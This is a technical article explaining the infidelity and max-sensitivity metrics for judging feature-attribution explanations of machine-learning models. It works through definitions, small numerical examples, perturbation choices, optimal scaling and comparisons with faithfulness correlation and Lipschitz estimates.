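# Infidelity and max-sensitivity: two metrics for judging attribution explanations

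## What attribution explanations are and what the two metrics ask of them

An attribution explanation gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for its part in one prediction. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the scores form a heatmap over the image. For a model that rates loan applicants, the features might be income, age and existing debt. In many methods, a score is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. The explanation is written Φ(f, x) because it depends on both the model f and the input x.

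Dozens of methods compute such scores, and they often disagree about the same prediction. Infidelity and max-sensitivity are two metrics for judging them. Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in the model's output when the input changes, so lower is better. Max-sensitivity measures how much the explanation can change when the input changes slightly, so a low value means a stable explanation. *How Sensitive are Sensitivity-Based Explanations?* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduced max-sensitivity in January 2019 and added infidelity in a revision later that year.

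### A small example

The problem also arises in models that are not neural networks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a formula that forecasts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, x₁ and x₂: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. If the person invests 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the forecast is 115,000 dollars, and the question is which investment matters more.

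An extra dollar in the first investment, x₁, adds 1.05 dollars to the forecast, while an extra dollar in the second, x₂, adds ten. The scores (1.05, 10) therefore rank the second investment higher. But the first investment contributes 105,000 of the 115,000 dollars and the second contributes 10,000 (the paper misprints this as 1,000), so the scores (105,000, 10,000) rank the first higher. Both explanations are correct. Ancona and colleagues call scores like (1.05, 10) local attributions, because they describe small changes around the actual input, and scores like (105,000, 10,000) global attributions, because they describe what a feature contributes compared with its absence.

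The baseline is the reference input that defines what it means for a feature to be absent. Here it is zero dollars. For images it is often a black picture, and for tables of data it is often the training mean. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline on the grounds that people assign blame in the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause.

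A perturbation is any deliberate change to the input, and it lets us test an explanation. Withdrawing 500 dollars from x₂ lowers the forecast by 5,000, as the local score of 10 implies. Withdrawing all 1,000 lowers it by 10,000, which is the global score. The test always succeeds for a linear formula like this one, but neural networks are not linear, and the methods give different explanations for them.

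### The methods that recur

The simplest method is the gradient, which scores each feature by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature at the point x. It can miss a feature that affects the output if the output is flat around x. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays constant. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and the only feature gets no credit.

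The same three researchers developed integrated gradients to fix this problem. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its actual and baseline values. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the average slope is 1/2 and the difference is 2, so x receives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

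Guided Backpropagation modifies ordinary backpropagation, which computes gradients by carrying a signal from the output back through the layers to the input. The guided version lets the signal through a ReLU only where the unit was active for this input and the signal is positive. Its heatmaps tend to look cleaner, but the scores are no longer gradients of the model's output.

SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a joint payoff among players. Starting from the baseline, it adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and scores each feature by the average change in the output when that feature is added. The exact calculation requires 2ᵈ evaluations for d features, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put its practical limit at about twenty features. KernelSHAP, the version for arbitrary models, instead samples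 combinations of features and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the gradients. The same averaging can be applied to other explanations, including those produced by the methods above.

### Why there is no answer key

A classifier can be tested against labelled data, but nobody has a set of correct scores for each pixel to test an explanation against, and often no such set could exist. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2 if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 if the baseline is (1, 0). Neither result contains an error, because each compares the input with a different baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which one is correct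 ill-posed unless the baseline is specified.

Human judgment is a poor test of an attribution explanation. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations close to their own expectations, which penalises methods that reflect the network more closely. Some researchers score a heatmap by how much of it falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object, which can mislead because the network may well use the surroundings. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, pixels on the leaf receive credit, perhaps rightly, when the network identifies a cabbage butterfly.

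The remaining option is to experiment on the model by deleting the pixels with the highest scores and checking whether the output drops. This is closer to what infidelity does. But a picture with deleted pixels may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of separated three sources of a bad result: the unnatural input, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving explanation method. They turned to axioms instead. Infidelity and max-sensitivity return to measurement, so the same difficulty applies to them.

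### Two questions, and why each needs the other

Infidelity tests whether an explanation predicts how the model's output changes. An evaluator perturbs the input, uses the explanation's scores to predict the change in output, then runs the model and compares the prediction with the actual change. Max-sensitivity tests whether the explanation itself stays about the same when the input changes slightly, so it doesn't require a comparison with the output.

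One reason to want stable explanations is practical. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, imagine a clinician whose software classifies a pathology image as malignant and highlights a region, which might then guide a biopsy. If the software also classifies an identical-looking image as malignant but highlights a different region, the clinician has little reason to trust either heatmap. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue on logical grounds that an explanation can stand in for the model around a point only if it stays roughly constant nearby.

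Stability alone is easy to achieve, however. An explanation that gives every pixel of every image a score of 1 has a max-sensitivity of exactly zero, but it contains no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues note that when a method averages an explanation over an ever larger neighbourhood, the result tends to a constant with zero sensitivity, so optimising for stability alone leads towards such explanations. A constant explanation can still be correct. The gradient of the investment formula is (1.05, 10) for every input, and it explains that formula perfectly. Max-sensitivity gives this gradient and the uninformative explanation the same score, so telling them apart requires a test against the model's output.

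Judging an explanation by prediction alone can also mislead. Yeh and colleagues construct an example with a function of two variables, a and b. Let k be the whole-number part of the gap between a and b. When k is even, the output is the larger of the two values minus k/2; when k is odd, it is the smaller value plus (k + 1)/2. At the point (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which gives all the credit to a. This gradient predicts the output exactly for perturbations small enough to keep the gap between 8 and 9. But if b increases by 0.2, to (20, 12.1), the output becomes 16.1 and the gradient becomes (0, 1), which gives all the credit to b.

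Larger perturbations also reveal the problem. Raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output by 2, to 18, although b had a score of zero. Averaging the gradient over a wide neighbourhood gives scores of about (0.5, 0.5), which predict this increase correctly and hardly change from point to point, so the two goals do not conflict in this function. Whether an explanation passes the prediction test depends heavily on which perturbations the tester chooses, and that choice is the main difficulty in computing infidelity.

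### Where the two questions came from

Infidelity builds on the completeness axiom, which requires an explanation's scores to add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom by construction. But completeness covers only the perturbation that removes every feature at once, so it doesn't establish whether the total is divided sensibly among the features.

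Ancona and colleagues extended the check to subsets. An explanation satisfies their property, Sensitivity-n, if the scores of every set of n features add up to the drop in output from removing those features. Completeness is the case where n is the total number of features. They also proved that none of the methods they studied can satisfy the property for every n unless the model behaves linearly. For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), for example, removing either feature lowers the output by 1, so each score would have to be 1. But removing both also lowers the output by 1, so the scores would have to sum to 1, not 2.

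Since perfect agreement between the summed scores and the actual drop in output was out of reach, they measured the correlation between the two. They computed it over one hundred random subsets for each input and each n, with n running from one feature to about 80 percent of them. The ranking of methods depended on n. Removing one feature at a time and recording the drop was the best way to identify the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as the subsets grew. They recommend integrated gradients and its relatives for capturing the joint effect of many features. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, even though the predicted changes become ten times too large. Infidelity averages a squared gap, so it does depend on the size of the scores.

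The stability question came out of research on adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an image makes a network misclassify it. Ghorbani and colleagues instead searched for the small perturbation that changed the explanation most while the predicted label stayed the same. They tried this on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Even when they skipped the search and shifted each pixel at random by 8 units up or down, on average less than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the gradient, for integrated gradients and for DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network. The perturbations found by searching changed the explanations far more. Max-sensitivity uses essentially the same search but doesn't require the predicted label to stay the same.

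Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured fragility with a local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input within a small neighbourhood. In one of their examples, two photographs of a bull mastiff look almost identical and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their gradient heatmaps differ markedly. SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs at perturbed inputs, were generally less stable than the gradient-based methods. Both rely on random sampling, so some of that instability may be sampling noise. Max-sensitivity is also a worst case over a neighbourhood, but it uses the change in the explanation without dividing by the change in the input.

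Researchers disagreed from the start about what to conclude from an unstable explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues say their attacks do not show that the methods are broken, because the gradient is the correct slope at both the original and the perturbed input, and the network's slope itself changes abruptly between them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model probably wants the explanation to include its erratic behaviour. Someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs an explanation at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more so. That seems right, so a high max-sensitivity does not automatically count against a method.

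The January 2019 paper by Yeh and colleagues examined only the stability of explanations, comparing changes in the explanation with changes in the prediction. On a small network for handwritten digits, the largest relative change in the gradient was between 3 and 14 times the largest relative change in the output, depending on the size of the neighbourhood. There must therefore be a nearby input where the explanation changes at least that many times as much as the prediction, because where the explanation changes most, the prediction can have changed by no more than its own maximum.

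That version used faithfulness to check its results and did not propose it as a new metric. The team borrowed the subset correlation from Ancona and colleagues but changed the perturbation. Setting pixels to zero favours bright pixels because it changes their values more, so the team shifted each chosen pixel by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction. The revision introduced infidelity, which replaced the correlation with the squared difference and let the user choose the perturbation.

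## Computing infidelity and choosing the perturbations

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, the retitled revision, define infidelity as follows:

INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[(IᵀΦ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a perturbation, a list with one number per feature, which the evaluator subtracts from the input x. The term f(x) − f(x − I) is the resulting drop in the model's output. The term IᵀΦ is the drop that the explanation predicts, calculated by multiplying each feature's entry in I by its score and adding up the results. The evaluator squares the difference between the two drops and takes the average, written E, over perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution. An infidelity of zero means that every prediction was right, and there is no upper limit.

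In the investment formula C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, withdrawing 500 dollars from the second investment is the perturbation I = (0, 500). Because the formula is linear, the scores (1.05, 10) have zero infidelity under any distribution of perturbations. For a nonlinear model, the infidelity depends on which perturbations the evaluator draws.

### Running the calculation

An exact average is rarely possible for a neural network, so evaluators use a Monte Carlo estimate. They compute the explanation once, at x. Then they draw a perturbation, run the model on x − I, record the squared gap and repeat. Yeh and colleagues drew 1,000 perturbations per image and averaged the results over 50 images. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of draws. But the actual drops do not depend on the explanation,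 so evaluators can reuse one set of model runs for every method they compare.

A classifier has one output per class, so the evaluator must choose a single number to serve as f. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses the score of the class that the model predicts for x, and keeps that class even if the prediction changes at a perturbed input. The score can be a probability or a logit, the raw value before conversion to a probability. Probabilities cannot change by more than 1, while logits can change by much more, so infidelities computed on the two are not comparable.

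As a small nonlinear example, suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ and the input is (2, 3), so the output is 6. The baseline is zero, and the evaluator removes the first feature, the second feature or both, each with probability 1/3. The perturbations are then (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). Each reduces the output to zero, so the actual drop is always 6.

The gradient at this point is (3, 2), which predicts drops of 6, 6 and 12. The first two predictions are right and the third is too high by 6, so the infidelity is (0 + 0 + 36)/3 = 12. An explanation that gives both features a score of zero would predict no change and have an infidelity of 36.

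### Local and global scores

Integrated gradients gives each feature a score of 3 in this example, and the two scores add up to the output of 6. These are global scores in the sense of Ancona and colleagues. But the infidelity formula multiplies each score by the change in its feature, so it requires local scores, which measure the change in output per unit of input. The evaluator converts the global scores to local ones by dividing each by the difference between the feature and its baseline, which gives (3/2, 3/3) = (1.5, 1).

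The local scores predict drops of 3, 3 and 6. The errors are 3, 3 and 0, so the infidelity is (9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6, half that of the gradient. Inserting (3, 3) directly, without the conversion, would give predictions of 6, 9 and 15 and an infidelity of 30. This mismatch of units would make the explanation score almost as badly as an all-zero one, which has an infidelity of 36.

The equivalent formula for global scores replaces I with a list z of ones and zeros, where a one marks a removed feature, and compares the sum of the removed features' global scores with the actual drop. Yeh and colleagues use this version for removals. They advise against comparing local explanations with global ones, since the two describe different aspects of the model. Their experiments compare global explanations on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour images) and ImageNet (photographs), but local explanations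 only on MNIST, on the grounds that the effect of changing a pixel's value makes more sense in greyscale than in colour.

### The perturbations to choose from

The definition leaves open how to draw I, and Yeh and colleagues list several options. The simplest is a fixed baseline x₀, where I is always x − x₀, which sets every feature to its baseline value at once. Infidelity is then the squared violation of the completeness axiom. Every method that satisfies completeness scores zero, so this test cannot rank integrated gradients against DeepLIFT, for example.

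Removing subsets of features is more demanding. The entries of I equal x − x₀ for the features in the subset and zero for the rest, as in the product example. The evaluator must decide how often subsets of each size occur, and this choice matters more than it may seem.

The baseline can also vary. The evaluator can draw x₀ from several reference inputs or use a noisy baseline. A noisy baseline adds Gaussian noise to a clean one, such as a black image or the mean input, for each draw. Yeh and colleagues describe the explanation that does best on this test as satisfying a robust version of completeness, because its scores must account for the drop in the model's output between the input and many reference points.

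For images, they also propose square removal, which deletes a randomly placed square patch. They argue that deleting scattered pixels removes little information because the surrounding pixels still show what was there. A large image also has too many subsets of pixels to cover, but few enough squares. Their squares ranged from 1 × 1 to 10 × 10 pixels on MNIST, from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 on CIFAR-10 and from 10 × 10 to 30 × 30 on ImageNet.

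Later papers have chosen other perturbations. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, draws 50 perturbations per image from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) multiplies each feature by a random number between 0 and 1, which halves its value on average. Both papers call the result infidelity. Yeh and colleagues intended infidelity to use significant perturbations and left insignificant ones to the sensitivity measure, so small Gaussian noise does not fit the original purpose well.

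Any perturbation that removes features also requires a baseline. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that the baseline significantly affects the output of faithfulness metrics, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that it can change how methods rank. The second paper studies deletion and insertion, which remove or add features in order of their scores, but infidelity also depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the product example moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the drops from removing the first feature, the second and both become 3, 4 and 5. With the model and input unchanged, the gradient's infidelity falls from 12 to 1.33, and that of integrated gradients, recomputed for the new baseline, falls from 6 to 0.67.

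A baseline can also leave some features untested. The background of an MNIST digit is black, so "removing" a background pixel by setting it to black changes nothing. The corresponding entry of I is always zero, so the pixel's local score has no effect on the explanation's infidelity. The noisy baseline does change background pixels, which probably explains why the best explanation under that test also marks areas that would raise the digit's score if they were brighter, such as the region above a 6.

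### The explanation with the lowest infidelity

For a given perturbation distribution, one can calculate which explanation has the lowest infidelity. Write Δ for the actual drop, f(x) − f(x − I), and expand the square:

E[(IᵀΦ − Δ)²] = ΦᵀMΦ − 2cᵀΦ + E[Δ²], where M = E[IIᵀ] and c = E[I·Δ]

The matrix M records how much the features change and how far they change together. The vector c records how each feature's change goes along with the drop in output. The expression is quadratic in Φ, so the minimum lies where its derivative, 2MΦ − 2c, is zero. If M is invertible, there is exactly one solution:

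Φ* = M⁻¹c

Finding the explanation with the lowest infidelity is ordinary linear regression without an intercept. The perturbations are the predictors, the drops in output are the responses, and the fitted coefficients are the explanation.

In the product example, averaging over the three removals gives M = [[8/3, 2], [2, 6]] and c = (8, 12). The solution is (2, 4/3), or (4, 4) in global form. It predicts drops of 4, 4 and 8, each off by 2, so its infidelity is 4. No pair of scores can do better, because none can match all three removals at once, as was also true of the same product at (1, 1). The error comes from the interaction between the features, not from a fault in the explanation method.

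Yeh and colleagues state the same result in terms of integrated gradients in their Proposition 2.1. The drop Δ always equals IᵀIG, where IG is the average gradient along the straight line from x − I to x. Substituting this into c gives Φ* = M⁻¹E[IIᵀ·IG]. The best explanation is therefore a weighted average of many average gradients, each with its own baseline x − I. Yeh and colleagues compare this to SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradients. Here the weights are matrices built from the perturbations, so larger perturbations count for more. Sarpong and Commey give the version without IG, which needs only the model's outputs and so also works for models without gradients, such as decision trees.

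The solution exists and is unique only if M is invertible, so the perturbations must vary in every direction of the input space. A fixed baseline fails this condition because it gives only one perturbation, so any explanation that correctly predicts that perturbation's effect is optimal. Black pixels with a black baseline also fail it, because their rows in M contain only zeros. Yeh and colleagues suggest using a pseudo-inverse, which picks one of the many solutions, or adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to M. For removals, they prefer the version with ones and zeros, whose matrix can be invertible even when many pixels are black.

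The calculation takes a lot of memory for images, since M has a row and a column for every feature. Yeh and colleagues estimated it from 20,000 perturbations. On ImageNet they saved memory by grouping pixels into 2 × 2 blocks, which reduces the number of entries in M by a factor of 16.

### How the perturbations favour particular methods

Several familiar explanations each minimize infidelity for a particular choice of perturbations. In the simplest cases, each perturbation changes a single feature. M is then diagonal, so each score has its own equation and the infidelity can reach zero. If the change is a small step ε, the best score for feature i is the drop in output divided by ε. As ε shrinks, this score approaches the partial derivative, so the gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time.

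If each perturbation instead sets one feature to zero, the best global score is the drop in output from removing that feature alone, which is what occlusion computes. With a fixed baseline, every explanation that satisfies completeness is optimal.

The Shapley value requires a particular mix of subset sizes. Let d be the number of features and s the number that the evaluator removes. Each subset of size s must have a probability proportional to

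(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, removing one particular feature has a weight of 0.1 and removing one particular set of five has a weight of about 0.0014, seventy times less. The formula divides by zero when s = d. In practice this means that the scores must match the drop from removing everything exactly, which is the completeness axiom, while the other subsets determine how to divide the total.

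The product example shows how easily the mix can change which explanation has the lower infidelity. Let p be the probability of removing both features, with the remaining probability split equally between removing only the first and removing only the second. The gradient is wrong only when both features are removed, so its infidelity is 36p. Integrated gradients is wrong only when one feature is removed, so its infidelity is 9(1 − p). The gradient therefore has the lower infidelity when p is below 1/5, and the order reverses above that. The best possible global score for each feature is 6(1 + p)/(1 + 3p). This equals 6, the occlusion score, when p is zero. It approaches 3, which is both the Shapley value and the integrated gradients score, as p approaches 1.

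Small perturbations can also reverse the order. When the evaluator removed the features, integrated gradients had an infidelity of 6 and the gradient had 12. If the evaluator instead changes each feature independently by +0.1 or −0.1, the actual drop is 3I₁ + 2I₂ − I₁I₂. The gradient predicts 3I₁ + 2I₂, so its error is the product I₁I₂, which is 0.01 in size, and its infidelity is 0.0001. Integrated gradients predicts half of the gradient's value and has an infidelity of 0.0326, more than 300 times as high.

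Something similar happens in any smooth model, because the gradient is the best linear description of small changes. Its error grows with the square of the perturbation's size, so its infidelity grows with the fourth power. Yeh and colleagues prove an upper bound of E[‖I‖⁴]·L²/2, where L limits the model's curvature in the region. In the product example the bound is 0.0002, twice the true value. When the perturbations are small, the infidelity of an explanation that differs from the gradient grows roughly with the square of their size, so the gradient's relative advantage increases as the noise shrinks. The bound does not cover ReLU networks, whose slope changes abruptly at certain points.

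The choice of perturbations therefore partly determines which explanation scores best. Shanklin and colleagues make this point about faithfulness measures in general. They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if the measures rank the same two explanations in opposite orders for some model and input. They prove that this is true of infidelity and two measures for selected sets of features: sufficiency, which checks whether the selected features alone support the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which checks whether removing them weakens the prediction. They conclude that choosing a measure is not a neutral technical decision. The product example shows that infidelity with removals and infidelity with small noise are also rank-non-equivalent.

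The experiments by Yeh and colleagues fit this pattern. For global explanations of MNIST digits under square removal, the explanation optimised for square removal had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP, 1.88 for integrated gradients and 2.38 for the gradient. Under the perturbations that define the Shapley value, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues describe the first result as expected and the second as a sanity check, so neither is evidence that one method is better in general. Comparisons between methods that were not optimised for the perturbations are more informative, because a result such as SHAP's lead over integrated gradients under square removal does not follow from the definition of infidelity.

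*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024) raises a related objection, that metrics that remove features in order of importance can resemble an explanation method so closely that they mainly measure similarity to it. The problem is exact for infidelity, because the optimal explanation for a given perturbation distribution is known in advance.

Yeh and colleagues regard the same fact as a strength. In their view, infidelity unifies apparently unrelated methods, which all minimise it under different perturbations, and researchers can design new methods by specifying new perturbations. This convincingly explains why methods disagree. The gradient and the Shapley value measure different things, and the perturbation distribution specifies what each one measures. But the framework does not determine which of these an evaluator should measure, and evaluators must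 decide that before they can rank methods.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of perturbation has to be based on the setting in which people will use the explanation. Their case study concerns the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. They examine a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons and find that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. In a more specific setting, Yeh and colleagues trained image classifiers that relied on either a picture in one half of the image or a caption in the other. Their perturbation was to remove the left or right half, which matches the question of which half the classifier relied on.

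### Optimal scaling

Some explanation methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, produce scores whose overall size has no particular meaning. Infidelity would penalise such a method for the size of its scores even if their proportions were good. Yeh and colleagues therefore multiply every explanation by the single number β that gives it the lowest infidelity, which they call optimal scaling. The formula is again a least-squares solution, this time with one unknown:

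β = E[(IᵀΦ)·Δ] / E[(IᵀΦ)²]

In the removal test, the best β is 2/3 for the gradient and 4/3 for integrated gradients. Both explanations then become (2, 4/3), the optimum, with an infidelity of 4. With perturbations of ±0.1, scaling also gives all three explanations the same infidelity, 0.0001. The scores match because the original explanations have the same proportions and differ only in size.

| Explanation | Local scores | Removal | Removal, after scaling | Changes of ±0.1 |
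|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | 12 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, 1) | 6 | 4 | 0.0326 |
| Optimum for removal | (2, 4/3) | 4 | 4 | 0.0145 |
| All scores zero | (0, 0) | 36 | 36 | 0.1301 |

Scaling makes comparisons fairer between methods that are not designed to predict the size of a change, but it discards information about methods that are. Integrated gradients, for instance, no longer satisfies completeness after its scores are multiplied by 4/3. Scaling can also hide the error in an explanation whose signs are all wrong. The scores (−3, −2) predict that the output will rise when it falls, but a β of −2/3 turns them into the optimum. An evaluator who wants to penalise wrong signs has to restrict β to positive values.

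The scaled and unscaled scores measure different things, so a paper that reports infidelity needs to state which one it used. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* includes β in its formula for infidelity, while *FRInGe* and *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* omit it.

### Perturbed inputs unlike the training data

Infidelity shares a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues raised about deletion tests. When a black square covers part of a photograph, the output may drop because the image is unnatural, not because of what the square covers. Manna and Sett list infidelity among metrics that do not check whether perturbed inputs still belong to the model's training distribution. Sarpong and Commey describe the model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation.

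An explanation that correctly predicts how the network responds to black squares will have low infidelity, even if that response is a poor guide to how the network handles ordinary photographs. Black squares are the right test for someone who wants to know how the network behaves when images are damaged or occluded, but they may mislead someone who wants to know why it classified an ordinary photograph as it did.

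A dishonest developer could also exploit the gap. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks on LIME and SHAP in which a model discriminates on real data but shows no bias on the artificial inputs those methods generate, so the explanations look harmless. An infidelity test that used the same kind of artificial inputs would probably give those explanations a good score, because they predict the model's behaviour on such inputs.

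One remedy is to fill the removed region with plausible content from a generative model, which keeps the perturbed image closer to the training data, but the evaluator then has to trust a second model. Another is to remove the features from the training data as well and retrain the network, a procedure called ROAR. This deals with the unfamiliar inputs, but it takes a lot of computation, and the explanation describes the original network rather than the retrained one. Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR from their framework because it intervenes on the model.

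Small noise mostly avoids this problem, since an image with faint noise still looks like the original. But it tests little more than the slope of the network around x, and a feature can matter a lot even where the slope is flat. In the earlier example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is zero and has an infidelity of zero, the best possible score, for any perturbation smaller than 1, although removing the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. Larger perturbations can show what a feature contributes, but they are also more likely to produce inputs unlike the training data, and no choice of distribution entirely avoids this conflict.

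### Correlation instead of squared error

Other researchers kept the correlation that infidelity replaced. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) define faithfulness as the Pearson correlation between summed scores and drops in output over random subsets of one fixed size. This is close to the measure Ancona and colleagues used, but it allows baselines other than zero. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate because it covers only some of the possible subsets. The measure is now usually called faithfulness correlation, and higher values are better.

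A correlation ignores the overall size of the scores, so the gradient and integrated gradients in the product example would count as equally good. Using a correlation closely resembles optimal scaling, after which infidelity equals E[Δ²]·(1 − ρ²), where ρ is a correlation computed without subtracting the averages. For a single input and a single set of perturbations, ranking explanations by scaled infidelity is therefore the same as ranking them by the absolute size of ρ. Pearson correlation does subtract the averages, and it keeps its sign, so an explanation with reversed signs gets a negative value.

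When all the subsets are the same size, subtracting the averages removes the effect of adding a constant to every score. If every subset contains 20 features, for example, adding 5 to every score adds 100 to every sum and leaves the correlation unchanged. Faithfulness correlation therefore cannot distinguish an explanation in which half the features count against the prediction from one in which every feature supports it, if their scores differ only by a constant. Infidelity can generally detect such a shift, even after scaling.

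The correlation can also be undefined. In the product example with a zero baseline, this happens because every removal lowers the output by 6, so the drops do not vary. With the baseline at (1, 1), removing the first feature lowers the output by 3 and removing the second lowers it by 4. Any explanation that gives the second feature the higher global score then has a correlation of 1 for subsets of size one, whether its scores are (3, 4) or (0, 1,000).

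Yeh and colleagues also preferred the squared error for mathematical reasons, because it is easier to optimise and the formula for the best explanation depends on it. A correlation may be enough for users who only need to know which groups of features matter more than others, but those who want to estimate how far the output would move need the squared error, without scaling.

Papers on image classifiers often use faithfulness correlation under the name μFidelity. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) adopts the formula from Bhatt and colleagues and notes that the choice of baseline is still an open question. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) both remove 20 percent of the variables at a time and measure the drop in the predicted probability. *Don't Lie to Me!* draws the baseline at random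 between 0 and 1, while *Making Sense of Dependence* fixes it at 0. Removing a black pixel therefore almost always brightens it with the random baseline but leaves it unchanged with the zero baseline.

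## Computing max-sensitivity and choosing the neighbourhood

Max-sensitivity is the largest distance between the explanation at an input x and the explanation at any input y within a radius r of x. Yeh and colleagues write it as follows:

SENS_MAX(Φ, f, x, r) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars denote a norm, a rule for measuring the length of a vector. The inputs and the explanations can use different norms. The norm on the inputs determines the shape of the neighbourhood, and the norm on the explanations determines what counts as a large change.

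In simple cases, we can work out the maximum by hand. The gradient of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ is (x₂, x₁), so changing the input by (δ₁, δ₂) changes the gradient by (δ₂, δ₁). If each feature can move by up to 0.1, the largest change in the gradient is (0.1, 0.1), which has a length of about 0.14.

For neural networks, evaluators usually estimate the maximum by sampling. They compute the explanation at x and at random points in the neighbourhood, then keep the largest distance between the explanation at x and any of the others. Yeh and colleagues drew 50 points per image.

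Max-sensitivity takes a lot of computation because every draw requires a new explanation. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* notes that the evaluator needs access to the explanation method itself, not just a finished heatmap. The explanations have to be recomputed for each method in a comparison, whereas the model runs for infidelity can be reused. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, put the computation for a method like integrated gradients at a million forward and backward passes, for 100 images with 50 draws each and 200 steps per explanation.

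### The relation to the Lipschitz ratio

Let L be the local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, the largest ratio of explanation change to input change within the radius r. Then for every y in the neighbourhood:

‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ ≤ L·‖y − x‖ ≤ L·r

This also holds for the worst y, so max-sensitivity is at most r times L. Both quantities must use the same norm on the inputs. If the neighbourhood lets each of 784 pixels change by 0.1 but the ratio uses Euclidean length, the longest perturbation has length 0.1·√784 = 2.8, and the bound becomes 2.8·L.

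The bound is of little use when L is very large, as it can easily be for the gradient of a ReLU network. For example, a small ReLU network can compute f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) exactly. The gradient is (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) where x₂ is larger, so it jumps by √2, or about 1.41, across the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The point (1, 0.82) can reach the diagonal if each coordinate moves by 0.09. If distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, L is therefore √2/0.09, or about 15.7, and with r = 0.1 the bound is 1.57. The point (1, 0.9998) is only 0.0001 from the diagonal, and there L exceeds 14,000. L grows without limit as the input approaches the diagonal, while the max-sensitivity stays at √2.

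Max-sensitivity is always finite if the explanation is bounded, because two explanations with norms of at most B can be at most 2B apart. Yeh and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer max-sensitivity to the Lipschitz ratio, as does the documentation of Captum, a software library of explanation methods.

The gradient of a smooth network changes gradually, so the ratio stays finite. For networks with softplus activations, a smooth approximation of ReLU, Yeh and colleagues state a bound of r times the product of ‖Wᵢ‖²/4 over the layers, where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the size of layer i's weights. The formula is correct for one layer but can fail for two. With one unit per layer and weights of 1 and 0.1, the gradient at x = 0 changes at a rate of about 0.014, but the formula's limit on that rate is below 0.001. Their simpler bound, r times the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, holds.

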